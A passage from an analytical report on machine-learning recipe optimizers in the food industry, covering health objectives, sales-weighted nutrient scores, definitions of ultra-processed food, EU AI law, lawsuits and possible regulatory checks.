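Population studies provide less direct evidence. *The collapse of the food matrix* cites meta-analyses in which the people who ate the most ultra-processed food had a 15 percent higher risk of death (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 22) and an 11 percent higher risk of cardiovascular disease than those who ate the least. Mattes calls such associations very small. If causal, they would still matter for foods that supply half of a country's calories, but heavy consumers differ from other people in many ways, and the harm may not come from overeating. Gearhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that preventable disease associated with these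 products kills one American every four minutes, or about 130,000 a year. That number measures the harm these foods cause only to the extent that the association is causal.

The second premise is the weakest. The trials are evidence against a strong link between liking and intake, because people ate much more on some diets than on others they liked equally. A link between repeat purchase and intake is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The third premise can be no stronger than the second, so the claim that machine learning is already making people overeat by improving recipes is unproven.

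A manufacturer could test the link between appeal and overeating with about 30 products from one category, such as biscuits. It already has liking scores and could get repeat-purchase rates from loyalty-card records. It would need to measure how much of each product people eat when they can have as much as they want. Correlations across the products would show whether liking or repeat purchase goes with higher intake, and whether the link remains after adjusting for energy density and texture.

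A more direct test would give two optimizers the same ingredients, one trained on liking and the other on repeat purchase, and feed the resulting foods to the same people for two weeks each. The Wageningen trial, with 41 people, measured its difference to within about 150 calories a day either way. Narrowing that margin to 50 calories would take roughly nine times as many people, or about 360.

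## Objectives that take health into account

A company could add a measure of health to its software's objective now, without first settling whether appeal causes overeating. The hard part is choosing the measure, because the cheap ones leave out how much people eat and the ones that include it are slow and expensive.

### What a health objective could measure

| Measure | What it covers | Cost to obtain | How a company could game it |
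|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | Nutrients per 100 grams | Almost nothing | Trim a recipe until it just passes |
| Energy density | Calories per gram | Almost nothing | Count a watery drink as part of the meal |
| Energy intake rate | Calories eaten per minute | A short eating test | Run the test with slow eaters |
| Ad libitum intake | Calories people eat when they can eat freely | A full meal per person per recipe | Make the food taste worse |
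| Sales-weighted score | Average nutrient score of everything a company sells | Sales and nutrient records | Sell more bottled water |
| Long-term health | Weight gain and disease | Thousands of people, for years | Hard to game, but too slow to steer a recipe |

A program can calculate composition and energy density thousands of times from the recipe alone. Energy density has the stronger link to overeating in feeding trials, but a simple cap on it is crude. A limit of 4 calories per gram would exclude almonds, which have about 6, as well as chocolate. Using energy intake rate instead would penalize almonds less because they take a long time to chew.

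Tac and Kuhl write that adding another nutritional property to a model is straightforward, since it becomes one more number attached to each recipe. That is true of the software, but food labels don't list eating rate, so someone must first measure it by watching people eat the food.

Ad libitum intake comes closest to what matters, but it is a poor objective on its own because people eat least of the foods they dislike. A company would have to look for low intake among recipes that people like, and measure intake at the next meal in case people compensate by eating more.

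Long-term health is the goal, but developers can't wait long enough to measure it. Suppose a new biscuit recipe makes an average difference of half a kilogram in body weight after a year, and people's weight changes have a standard deviation of 5 kilograms. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Using several measures in stages is probably the practical approach. The program could screen thousands of recipes by energy density, staff could time people eating the best twenty, and the company could measure intake for the last two or three.

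### A weight or a cap

Anna Thomas, who worked on the plant-based yoghurt, described food design to FoodIngredientsFirst as an "optimization problem" that balances liking against constraints such as cost and nutrition. Health can enter such a problem in two ways. The company can subtract a penalty from the score:

maximize L(x) − λR(x)

or it can set a limit:

maximize L(x), subject to R(x) ≤ c

Here x is the recipe, L is its predicted liking score, R is its energy intake rate, and c is the cap. The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points of liking the company will give up to lower the rate by one calorie per minute.

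The table gives the totals for three invented snacks under different objectives, with the winner in bold. Cheese puffs have a liking score of 7.4 and an energy intake rate of 110 calories per minute, seeded crackers have 7.1 and 70, and roasted chickpeas have 6.6 and 45.

| Objective | Cheese puffs | Seeded crackers | Roasted chickpeas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking only | **7.40** | 7.10 | 6.60 |
| Weighted, λ = 0.005 | **6.85** | 6.75 | 6.38 |
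| Weighted, λ = 0.01 | 6.30 | **6.40** | 6.15 |
| Weighted, λ = 0.03 | 4.10 | 5.00 | **5.25** |
| Cap of 80 calories per minute | over the cap | **7.10** | 6.60 |
| Cap of 50 calories per minute | over the cap | over the cap | **6.60** |

The puffs rank first when λ is below 0.0075, and the chickpeas rank first when it is above 0.02. A company could therefore set λ at 0.005, say that its software "takes health into account", and continue to sell the same puffs.

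A cap is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone with a stopwatch and a kitchen scale can test whether a snack stays under 80 calories per minute. But as with the biscuit's sugar cap, the company has no reason to go lower. Suppose the developers find that softer crackers would score 7.15 for liking, at 79 calories per minute. Under the cap of 80, the program picks the softer crackers. With λ at 0.01 instead of a cap, their total is 6.36, which is lower than the originals' total, so the program keeps the originals.

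A thorough search will also tend to pick recipes whose energy intake rate the model underestimates. The company could therefore cap the predicted rate at 70 instead of 80, then time people as they eat the chosen recipe to check its actual rate.

### How much liking a company would have to give up

Moving from puffs to crackers lowers liking by 0.3 points in the example. The drop in liking was too small to detect in the two-week Wageningen trial and the interim results of the NIH four-diet trial.

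However, those researchers built each diet from different foods, whereas a snack company would have to make an existing product chewier. People who buy cheese puffs want them to melt in the mouth, and a chewy one seems stale. The trials show that a company could sell other foods that people would like as much, but not that it could make every product it already makes slower to eat. Kevin Hall, who led the NIH trials, told IFT that food scientists and nutrition scientists should "reengineer foods for better health" together and run clinical trials of the results.

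### One score for everything a company sells

Investors and campaigners mostly ask about a company's whole range. A common measure is the sales-weighted average:

S = (q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + q₃n₃ + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …)

Here q is the number of tonnes sold of each product and n is its nutrient score. With the UK score, a lower average is better. This measure has an advantage over scoring recipes one at a time, because a healthy product that nobody buys doesn't improve it.

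It can still improve while a company sells more of its worst product, as in this invented case:

| | Nutrient score | Tonnes sold, year 1 | Tonnes sold, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate biscuits | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Oat bars | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Bottled water | 0 | 50 | 130 |
| **Average score, all products** | | **10.5** | **8.3** |
| **Share of tonnes that pass the UK score** | | **50%** | **60%** |
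| **Average score, food only** | | **14.0** | **14.7** |

The company sold a fifth more chocolate biscuits, but both measures that cover the whole range improved because it also sold much more water. *Healthy food sales reporting*, by the British charity Food Foundation, warns that companies could improve their results this way with water and diet drinks, which weigh a lot. It adds that a restaurant could give away side salads, which would count as healthier sales even if customers didn't eat them.

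Leaving out drinks solves part of the problem. The innovation charity Nesta left them out when it proposed that every large British supermarket chain reach 69 on a converted, sales-weighted version of the UK score, on which higher is better. According to The Grocer, the best chain already scored 68.4. But no average can show a rise in total consumption. If the same customers buy 10 percent more of every product, S stays the same. A company would also have to publish totals, such as the calories it sold, to show the increase.

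A company's figure for healthier sales also depends on the unit of measurement and on which products are included. Food Foundation reports that Sainsbury's measures healthier sales by weight and Tesco by number of items, so a six-pack of small yoghurts and a one-kilogram tub each count once at Tesco. Some manufacturers use revenue, so a company can improve its result by charging more for its healthier products. According to Ingredients Network, healthier products made up 38 percent of Nestlé's 2024 sales excluding pet care and non-food products, and 30 percent including them.

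*UK Food Sector Transparency* (2026), a Food Foundation briefing for investors, recommends publishing both the average score and the share that passes, and there is a good case for doing so. If a confectioner lowers a chocolate bar's score from 24 to 22, the average improves but the share doesn't, since the bar still fails. The share is easier to understand, but it doesn't show how bad the failing products are.

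Premier Foods, which makes Mr Kipling cakes, has published both the share of its sales volume that passes the current UK score and its average score. The Grocer reports that the share rose from 53 to 60 percent in three years, while the average improved from 7.26 to 6.78. A food passes with a score of 3 or less. If both figures weight products by volume, the 40 percent that fail must average at least 12.

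ATNi's *Global Index 2027 Methodology* (2026) describes how a Dutch foundation, the Access to Nutrition initiative, will rate 25 of the world's largest manufacturers. For the first time, ATNi will itself calculate changes in the sales-weighted sodium, sugar and saturated fat of their products, replacing 12 indicators that relied on companies' own targets and reports. That should make the ratings harder to manipulate. But when a product comes in several pack sizes, ATNi analyzes only the smallest, so a company could introduce a much larger bag of crisps without affecting its rating.

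### What people want on reflection

A measure of health doesn't capture what customers want, which can differ from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. What people reach for shows their momentary preferences, which may differ from the reflective preferences they would endorse if they stopped to think.

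The paper is about online platforms, but its model works just as well for snacks. After each piece, there is a probability q that the eater still really wants more. Once that desire is gone, there is a probability p each time that the eater takes another piece anyway, on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Each piece the eater really wants has a value v, and every piece has a cost W. In the paper, W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing, but for a snack it could include the calories. On average,

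pieces eaten = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| | Pieces wanted | Extra pieces on impulse | Pieces eaten | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snack (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish snack (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | **9** | **1** |
| More satisfying snack (q = 0.89, p = 0) | 9 | 0 | **9** | **9** |

People eat nine pieces of each of the last two snacks, so a system trained only on consumption would rate them equally, even though one gives the eater nine times as much benefit as the other. If the company made the moreish snack even harder to resist, consumption and sales per customer would rise steadily until the net benefit fell below zero. Customers who could foresee that outcome would then stop buying the snack, and sales per customer would collapse.

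Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to tell the two cases apart, and a food company could adapt them. The company could ask people how many pieces they meant to eat and compare the answer with how many they ate. It could divide a packet into smaller inner bags, because people eating on impulse are more likely to stop when they have to open another bag. It could also check loyalty-card data to see whether a new recipe leads regular customers to buy more while fewer households buy the product at all, which would suggest moreishness.

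None of these signals should be the whole objective. A program that only minimized regret could make the snack so unpleasant that nobody would buy it, and so nobody would regret eating it. Some moreish food is also more enjoyable, and in one of the paper's examples people are best off when food is moderately moreish.

The paper treats food as the simpler case, because it stretches its metaphor to imagine a host who can "bioengineer chips with incredible precision to maximize your consumption". A food company using a recipe optimizer trained on repeat purchases would come somewhat closer to doing this.

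### The charge of paternalism

A critic could answer that the guest is an adult who can decide what to eat. Some people finish a bag of crisps during a film, enjoy it and don't regret it. Others say afterwards that they should have stopped, but only because that seems the respectable thing to say. On this view, a company that treats the regretful answer as the true preference is substituting its own judgment for the customer's. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the long-run self's point of view as an assumption and don't refute this objection.

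One reply is that no recipe is neutral. A company that optimizes for repeat purchase already favors its customers' impulses, and they didn't agree to that either. A better reply is that the company can ask buyers what they want. If most say they would prefer a packet that is easier to put down, selling one respects their judgment, and the company can still sell the original. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point with their party example, in which the best host keeps serving crisps but refills that bowl more slowly than the salad.

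The objection is strong against a company that guesses what its customers would want on reflection, but weak against one that asks them and leaves them a choice. A shopper who tells an app to stop suggesting sweets can't reasonably complain when it does. Quietly taking salt out of a soup is harder to defend on grounds of consent because nobody agreed to it, though anyone who misses the salt can add it back. A legal cap on every snack on the market can't rest on individual consent and would need another justification, such as protecting children or reducing costs to others.

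### People who need more calories, and people with less money

Not everyone benefits from eating less. An older person who is losing weight or a patient recovering from surgery may need energy-dense food that is easy to swallow. A company making food for them should replace the cap on energy intake rate with a minimum. The right limit depends on who the product is for, and all kinds of people eat ordinary snacks.

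Current personalized recipes don't solve this problem, although personalization could help. Tac and Kuhl used a model to design four burgers for people of different ages, sexes and activity levels. Each has 500 calories, although an active young adult needs far more food than a sedentary older one. One contains 2,481 milligrams of sodium, or 108 percent of the American daily limit, which a simple constraint would have prevented.

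A less energy-dense food can also cost more per calorie. If a 500-calorie bag of crisps and a 250-calorie vegetable snack both cost $2, the vegetable snack costs twice as much per calorie, which matters to someone struggling to buy enough food. Nutrition Insight's *ATNI calls for affordable nutrition as low-income countries face food disparities* reports that 52 percent of households in low- and middle-income countries can't afford a healthy diet, and that only 30 percent of the large manufacturers ATNi assessed have any strategy for affordable nutrition.

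A company could also make price a constraint, so that the program considers only recipes the company can sell for no more than the current product. If the search found no acceptable recipe, the company would know that meeting its health target would raise the price beyond what some customers can afford.

Averages across countries can hide the same problem. Alberta Farmer Express' *Food companies sell products that are less healthy in poorer countries* reports that manufacturers' products averaged 1.8 out of 5 in poorer countries and 2.3 in rich ones on the Health Star Rating, a nutrition score from Australia and New Zealand. ATNi (2025) therefore asks companies to break down their results by region or country where relevant.

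### Would a company do this unprompted?

A company can take sugar out of a biscuit and still sell as many packets. Getting people to eat less is much harder to reconcile with sales. To keep its revenue, the company would have to earn more per gram, as it does with customers who eat less because they take GLP-1 drugs, or win customers from competitors. But a competitor with a snack that is harder to stop eating would be trying to do the same.

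The evidence on how healthier products affect profits is limited. ATNi (2024) found that companies with broader, healthier ranges had average operating margins of 15.2 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for their peers. This is a correlation, and profitable companies may find it easier to pay for better ingredients. The comparison also doesn't show what happens to a product's sales after its recipe changes. The failure of the low-fat Lunchables is weak evidence of how healthier recipes affect sales, because their taste changed too.

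Investors have pushed food companies to sell healthier products, mainly because they worry about regulation, lawsuits and damage to reputations. Campbell's, PepsiCo and other manufacturers have also warned of new rules, lawsuits, reformulation costs and weaker demand (Crawford, 2026, *Big Food warns growing scrutiny of ultra-processed foods could hit sales*).

The pressure seems to have had some effect. Of the 37 large food businesses that Food Foundation tracks in the UK, 18 now publish data on healthier sales or have a target for them. Only seven retailers did in its previous analysis, which left out manufacturers. The charity credits both investors and the prospect of mandatory reporting. Worldwide, the healthier share of large manufacturers' sales rose from 21 percent in 2018 to 27 percent in 2021 and 34 percent in ATNi's 2024 index, according to Sustainable Investor's *Marginal Progress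 by Major Firms on Healthier Food Sales*. Changes in which companies ATNi assessed may explain part of the rise. Ingredients Network reports that only nine of the 30 companies in the latest index got at least half their sales from healthier products.

Most of these companies faced possible regulation when they acted. In September, five large manufacturers promised to report their UK sales of healthy food from 2027 (West, 2026, *Leading manufacturers commit to reporting on healthy food sales*). They did so ahead of mandatory rules, according to *Danone, Intersnack to report on "healthy food" sales in UK* (Bhowmik, 2026). An unnamed source told The Grocer that Premier Foods published its figures to get the government to drop the stricter nutrient score, which many of the company's reformulated cakes might fail. The figures are useful even if that is true.

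A company can have a health target and still plan to sell more. Nestlé has adopted a sales-weighted average score, but in June 2026 its chief executive put growth in sales volume at the centre of its strategy, with coffee and confectionery performing best (Eastlake, 2026, *Nestlé doubles down on growth in bold strategy shift*). If plain coffee counts as healthy in the average, growth in coffee sales could offset the effect of growth in chocolate sales on the score, as bottled water did in the earlier example.

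ATNi will also check whether companies tie executives' pay to their nutrition strategy. Such a link could matter more than a published promise, although in ATNi's earlier indexes, companies with better nutrition governance didn't necessarily sell healthier products.

All these targets concern the composition of what a company sells, and none commits it to limiting how much people eat. The threat to revenue may make companies hesitate to go first. Even composition targets get harder with time. Tesco has met its goal of getting 65 percent of sales from healthier products, but its chief executive, Ken Murphy, says each further gain is "progressively more difficult" (Ingredients Network's *Tesco hits healthy food sales target* (2026)). Murphy wants the government to require reporting from the whole industry, including restaurants. The government promised in July 2025 to make large food companies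 report, but it had not published its consultation by 12 November 2026, according to Obesity Health Alliance's *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time* (2026).

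## Legal and regulatory checks on food-optimizing systems

Food law mostly concerns what a product contains and what its label claims. A few rules, such as England's limits on where shops can display less healthy food and the UK's restrictions on advertising it, also use a nutrient score. As long as the ingredients are safe and the label is accurate, a company can train a recipe optimizer on almost any target.

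### Ingredient safety

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use a new food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognize the substance as safe for its intended use. Just Food dates this exemption, called GRAS, to 1958. Companies can decide for themselves that a substance qualifies and sell it without telling the FDA, as PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) explains.

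That may change if the US health department (HHS) adopts the proposal in *Secretary Kennedy Announces Landmark Food Policy Reforms* (2026) to make companies notify the FDA. According to Sherman (2026), in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, the agency was still collecting comments in October, and its officials stressed that qualifying substances would remain exempt from approval. Critics quoted in Food Safety Tech's *Beltway Beat* object that companies would still judge safety themselves. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, welcomes the proposal but warns that it lacks clear enforcement and leaves a gap for the thousands of chemicals already in use.

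Even a finished rule would rarely affect a recipe optimizer, since most searches recombine ingredients that companies already use.

Safety reviewers estimate how much of a substance people will eat to check that the dose is safe. Suppose an emulsifier makes up 0.5 percent of a biscuit and the safe limit is 1,500 milligrams a day (the figures are invented). Someone who eats 40 grams of biscuits a day gets 200 milligrams. If the emulsifier makes the biscuit so soft that the same person eats 60 grams, the dose rises to 300 milligrams, still far below the limit. The safety calculation leaves out the 100 or so extra calories the person eats each day.

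US regulators also study how much people eat when they set the serving sizes on nutrition labels, because the law defines a serving as the amount people customarily consume. If people eat more of a food, its official serving eventually grows. In 2016, for example, the FDA raised the serving of ice cream from half a cup to two-thirds of a cup. In the EU, companies need evidence and authorization to advertise that a food reduces hunger, but these requirements don't apply to selling foods that leave people hungry.

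The main exception is infant formula. FDA rules generally require the maker of a new formula to run a growth study lasting at least 15 weeks. For ordinary foods, the US, the UK and the EU do not require companies to measure how much of the finished product people eat.

### Legal definitions of ultra-processed food

On 2 December 2026, the US departments of health and agriculture published the first draft of a federal definition. Bevlab's *Federal Ultra-Processed Food Draft Flags Every Sucralose Energy Drink* (2026) gives its two criteria. A processed food counts as ultra-processed if it contains either

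- (a) a certified colour or a nonnutritive sweetener, such as sucralose, or
- (b) a chemical preservative, or an added ingredient that imparts sweetness, flavour or texture.

Criterion (b), unlike criterion (a), has exceptions for infant formula, medical foods, single-ingredient foods, whole foods processed only in listed ways, and foods that qualify as "healthy" under FDA rules. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, estimated that the definition could cover roughly 70 percent of the food in American grocery stores.

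The first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods is for research only, and the public has 30 days to comment, according to *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (ABC News, 2026). The departments advise states not to write the definition into law yet. *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has said it could inform front-of-pack labels.

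California already defines ultra-processed food for schools in Assembly Bill 1264, which the governor signed in October 2025. To qualify, a food must contain a listed type of additive, such as an emulsifier, thickener or flavouring. It must also either contain a sweetener such as sucralose or stevia, or be high in saturated fat, sodium or added sugar. The state health department has until June 2028 to decide which of these foods are "of concern". Schools must begin phasing those out by July 2029 and stop serving them by July 2035. *Are we getting any closer to defining and labeling ultraprocessed foods?* (Link, 2026) reports that California is also working on labels.

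The definitions disagree about quite ordinary foods:

| Food | Nova group 4? | Federal draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cola with sucralose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sweetened yoghurt thickened with pectin | Yes | Yes, unless "healthy" | Yes, if over 10% of calories are added sugar |
| Chickpea pasta with xanthan gum | Yes | Yes, unless "healthy" | No, if low in salt, sugar and saturated fat |
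| Shortbread of flour, butter, sugar and salt | No, by the ingredient test | Unclear | No |

The shortbread's classification is unclear. Sugar is an added ingredient that imparts sweetness, so the answer depends largely on whether officials would count sugar and butter as whole foods. The pasta example comes from *Paracelsus Weeps* (Klatt, 2026), which compares the pasta with another brand made only of chickpeas. Factories grind and extrude both, and their nutrients are similar, but only the first contains an additive.

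California's nutrient condition makes the law harder to avoid with a trivial change, and also spares foods like the pasta. It seems the better design for school meals.

None of these definitions includes energy density, the property most strongly linked to overeating in the feeding trials. In *Ultra-Processed Foods; Request for Information* (2025), FDA and USDA asked whether energy density and palatability should count, according to Manatt's *How Do You Define Ultra-Processed Food?*. CSPI (2025) recommended including foods with high calorie density. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argued that a definition based on Nova was already accepted, and the draft is closer to that view. The draft would probably put the NIH's two kinds of ultra-processed diet in the same class, although people ate far more on the more energy-dense one.

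A search program could treat criterion (a) as a constraint and replace a soft drink's sucralose with sugar. The drink would still meet criterion (b) if it contained added flavouring, and it would have more calories. Klatt similarly points out that removing the additives from sugary drinks, granola and packaged snacks would leave the properties with known risks. The exception for "healthy" foods gives companies a better incentive. Susan Mayne, a former FDA official, explains that a yoghurt with more than 2.5 grams of added sugar can't use it (Mayne (2026), in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*). If the definition ever had commercial consequences, many yoghurts would probably contain exactly 2.5 grams, the kind of bunching that Chile's limits produced.

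In 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on a guideline about ultra-processed food. *The coming UPF regulation revolution* (Hyslop, 2026) counts WHO proposals among the pressures on manufacturers. WHO guidelines advise governments and don't bind companies.

### FoodProX and how to game it

The federal departments have asked whether objective measurements could classify foods better than ingredient lists. Researchers have built one candidate, FoodProX, which Menichetti, Ravandi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Machine learning prediction of the degree of food processing*. It estimates a food's Nova group from its nutrients. The model is a random forest, in which many decision trees each vote for a group. The share of votes for group 1 (p₁) and for group 4 (p₄) give a processing score:

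FPro = (1 − p₁ + p₄) / 2

The score runs from near 0 for food that looks unprocessed to near 1 for food that looks ultra-processed. Raw onion scores about 0.02 and onion rings almost 1.

The model separates the four groups well. Given one random food from group 4 and one from another group, it ranks the group 4 food as more likely to be ultra-processed about 98 percent of the time. But the researchers measured this on foods that already had a Nova label, about a third of the government database they used. Mixed dishes are harder to label, so the model may be less accurate on them. It was also trained on human labels, and specialists don't always agree on these labels.

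Nutrients are an indirect sign of processing. The emulsifier that puts a wholegrain loaf in Nova group 4 barely changes its nutrients, so the loaf's FPro score would barely change either. A rule that relied only on the model would let companies use such additives freely.

A company could also use the model in its recipe search to find the cheapest change that lowers the score. Each tree splits foods at particular values, such as 400 milligrams of sodium. Suppose 5 percent of the trees put a snack in group 1 and 80 percent put it in group 4, for an FPro of 0.875. If a small cut in sodium switches 30 of 100 trees from group 4 to group 3, FPro falls to 0.725, although people would eat just as much of the snack.

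A model that uses a hundred nutrients is harder to game than one that uses the dozen on a label, because changing a recipe changes many of them at once. Regulators could also combine the model with an ingredient test. Keeping the model secret would be hard because a company needs to know before launch whether its product is legal, and if it can check one recipe, it could check thousands to find one that passes.

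### A snack maker and a delivery app under EU law

Suppose a snack company in Germany trains its recipe optimizer on repeat purchases, and the optimizer selects a soft biscuit. A delivery app that ranks products by the predicted chance of an order then starts showing the biscuit late in the evening to people who buy a lot of biscuits.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain harmful manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. A regulator would have to establish four things:

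1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The recipe optimizer almost certainly falls outside the ban because it never interacts with the person who eats the biscuit, and a soft texture is a property of the food rather than a technique the software uses on a customer.

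The ranking model does interact with customers, but a list of recommendations isn't deceptive, and under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. A false message that only two packets were left would be deceptive, but the regulator would still have to show significant harm. According to the preamble, that harm can build up over time. An extra 70 calories a day, the difference between the two invented biscuits, might add one to two kilograms of body weight in a year, but it would be very hard to prove how much of that the ranking caused.

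A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It doesn't require deception and covers a system's effects as well as its aims. The most likely target would be a model that had learned to send late-night offers to children, or to people whose orders suggest an eating disorder. The regulator would again have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm.

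The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that carry duties to manage risks and keep technical records. The list doesn't include recipe design or food ranking, but it does include software that assigns work based on people's behaviour. A food delivery app might therefore have to document what it optimizes when assigning orders to couriers, but not when choosing which desserts to show.

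EU platform law covers more of the ranking. Under the Digital Services Act, all but small platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks to public health, offer a ranking that doesn't use profiling, and pay for yearly independent audits. A mid-sized delivery app only has to explain its parameters, and a sentence about "popularity and your past orders" could be enough. A supermarket app that sells only its own stock generally falls outside these rules.

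The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act. Its consultation covered misleading interface design, addictive design and unfair personalization, so a future law might restrict the late-night offers.

| | Recipe optimizer | Ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban (law) | Almost certainly outside | Covered only in extreme cases |
| AI Act, high-risk list (law) | Not listed | Not listed |
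| Digital Services Act (law) | Outside | Must explain main parameters; audits for the largest platforms |
| Digital Fairness Act (planned) | Probably outside | Could restrict unfair personalization |

### The Martinez and San Francisco lawsuits

American lawsuits could affect how companies formulate food. Bryce Martinez, who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease as a teenager, sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and other manufacturers in December 2024 for failing to warn consumers about ultra-processed food. A judge dismissed the first version in 2025 as "woefully deficient". Martinez added details of what he had eaten, but the federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the case permanently in June 2026. It found that he had not adequately connected the companies' products to his illnesses (Zimmerman, 2026, *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*). His lawyers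 said in July that they would appeal (O'Brien, 2026, *Lawyers seek revival of failed UPF lawsuit against Big Food*).

Diabetes has many causes, and someone who eats products from a dozen companies can rarely show which company's products contributed to the disease. Better population studies wouldn't fully solve this problem, because they estimate average risk rather than the cause of one person's disease.

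In December 2025, San Francisco sued a similar group of companies for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. Its suit avoids part of the problem because the city doesn't have to prove that a particular biscuit made a particular resident ill, but it must still show that the companies' conduct contributed substantially to harm across the community. The law firm Haynes Boone reported in August 2026 that the case had returned from federal to state court and was pending there. A judge denied the city's request to recover the $83,000 it had spent on keeping the case in state court (O'Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*).

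Haynes Boone also expects lawyers to cite the federal definition in such cases. The draft advises against using it in litigation as a unified definition, but a state judge can decide how much weight to give it.

If the San Francisco case gets past the early motions, the city can demand documents. The most useful would be the objectives and weights of recipe models, their training data, any tests of fullness or intake, and the recipes that developers rejected. A document showing that a company had maximized packets per household and knew that people were eating more would be much stronger evidence than anything now public. Martinez would probably need to win the appeal before demanding documents.

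The public would not necessarily see what companies disclose to the city, since companies can ask the judge to protect trade secrets. Lawsuits against tobacco companies eventually made millions of pages public, including those Laura Schmidt used to study Lunchables. But that took years, and it was possible because the companies had kept the documents, whereas a food company that never recorded its model's objective would have little to hand over.

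### Four possible checks

The four checks below differ in legal status. Those marked "suggestion" in the table are ideas for extending existing practice, not government proposals.

| Check | Status | Cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of healthy sales | Proposed: the UK government has promised to require it | Low | Sell more water; choose a flattering unit |
| Records of objectives and constraints | Suggestion; already law for high-risk AI in the EU | Low | Write a vague objective; make the real choice outside the software |
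| Intake tests before launch | Suggestion | Moderate | Compare the product with one that people already overeat |
| Audits of ranking systems | Law for the largest platforms in the EU; food measures are a suggestion | Low to moderate | Treat the auditors' accounts differently |

The UK government's plan for reporting healthy sales is the most practical check, because large companies already have sales data and many calculate nutrient scores to comply with the placement and advertising rules. It would work best if companies had to publish the tonnes and calories they sold at each nutrient score, with food and drink separate. Chocolate will always score badly, so comparisons should be made within a category and over time. Sales figures can't show what objective an optimizer was given, however.

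The AI Act already requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe what the system is designed to optimize. A food company could keep a similar record for each recipe project, listing the objective, weights, constraints, training data and final choice. For the two hypothetical biscuits, the record would show that the program chose the soft one for its repeat purchases rather than its taste scores.

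A company could get around a requirement to record what its program optimizes by calling the objective "satisfaction", which could mean a taster's rating or a second purchase. The record should therefore name the exact variable in the training data. It also has to cover human decisions, because a manager could ask the program for the 20 best-liked recipes and then pick the one that sells fastest.

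Companies would object that their recipes are secret. Regulators could inspect the records in confidence, but in the United States that would probably require a new law. The FDA's power to demand food companies' records excludes recipes, research data and most sales data, which is nearly everything these records would contain.

A company could measure how a new recipe changes intake by giving people the old recipe on one day and the new one on another, and weighing what they leave. If the difference between a person's two sessions has a standard deviation of 100 calories, testing about 32 people gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50-calorie change. The same chance of detecting a 20-calorie change requires 196 people. At an assumed $150 per person per session, the tests would cost about $10,000 and $59,000. The larger figure is within the range companies pay for outside taste tests,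 so they could afford it for a best-selling biscuit but not for every seasonal flavour. A sales threshold could exempt small companies.

The effect of a limit on intake depends on the comparison product. If a rule allowed each new recipe to raise intake by up to 10 percent over the last one, five changes of 9 percent each would all pass, and people would end up eating 54 percent more. A fixed benchmark for each category would prevent this. Single-session tests also miss what people eat later in the day, and the weaker result of the 11-day Wageningen trial suggests that effects can shrink over time. Because of these weaknesses, publishing the results would be better than banning products that fail.

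**Audits of rankings.** Outside researchers can cheaply create test accounts to audit rankings, as they have done for advertising platforms, but an app might detect the accounts. An auditor with access to the company's own data could compare ordinary customers with a random group who see a simpler ranking. If monthly calories ordered had a standard deviation of 5,000 across customers, an audit with 10,000 customers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of about 200 calories a month, or 7 a day. It would measure only orders from that app, so it would not show whether people who ordered less cooked more. Under the Digital Services Act, the platforms pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor and charging the company.

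### Industry objections

Consumer Brands (2025), an American manufacturers' association, argues that agencies should consider rules only if research establishes a causal connection between types of food and health outcomes. This is a serious objection to bans and warning labels, because much about the effects of processing remains uncertain. It is a much weaker objection to rules requiring records and intake tests, because companies hold much of the data needed to determine whether the connection exists. Requiring proof before that evidence can be collected would leave the question unresolved indefinitely.

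Trade groups also say that the federal definition would raise grocery costs and confuse shoppers, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *New ultra-processed definition could set up food fight over package labels* (2026). A label that covers 70 percent of the products in a shop could well confuse shoppers, but confidential records and audits would not, and they would cost little for a company that sells millions of packets. Reformulation, however, could raise costs, as school nutrition directors have said about the new federal proposals for school meals, which would both cap sugar and ban artificial sweeteners.

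Mayne's constitutional objection applies mainly to labels. In the United States, an order to print "ultra-processed" on a packet would force the company to speak against its own product, and Mayne doubts the science is strong enough for the order to survive in court. A duty to give records to a regulator in confidence should be easier to defend. A duty to publish intake results would be harder to defend than confidential reporting but easier than a label, and companies would probably challenge it.
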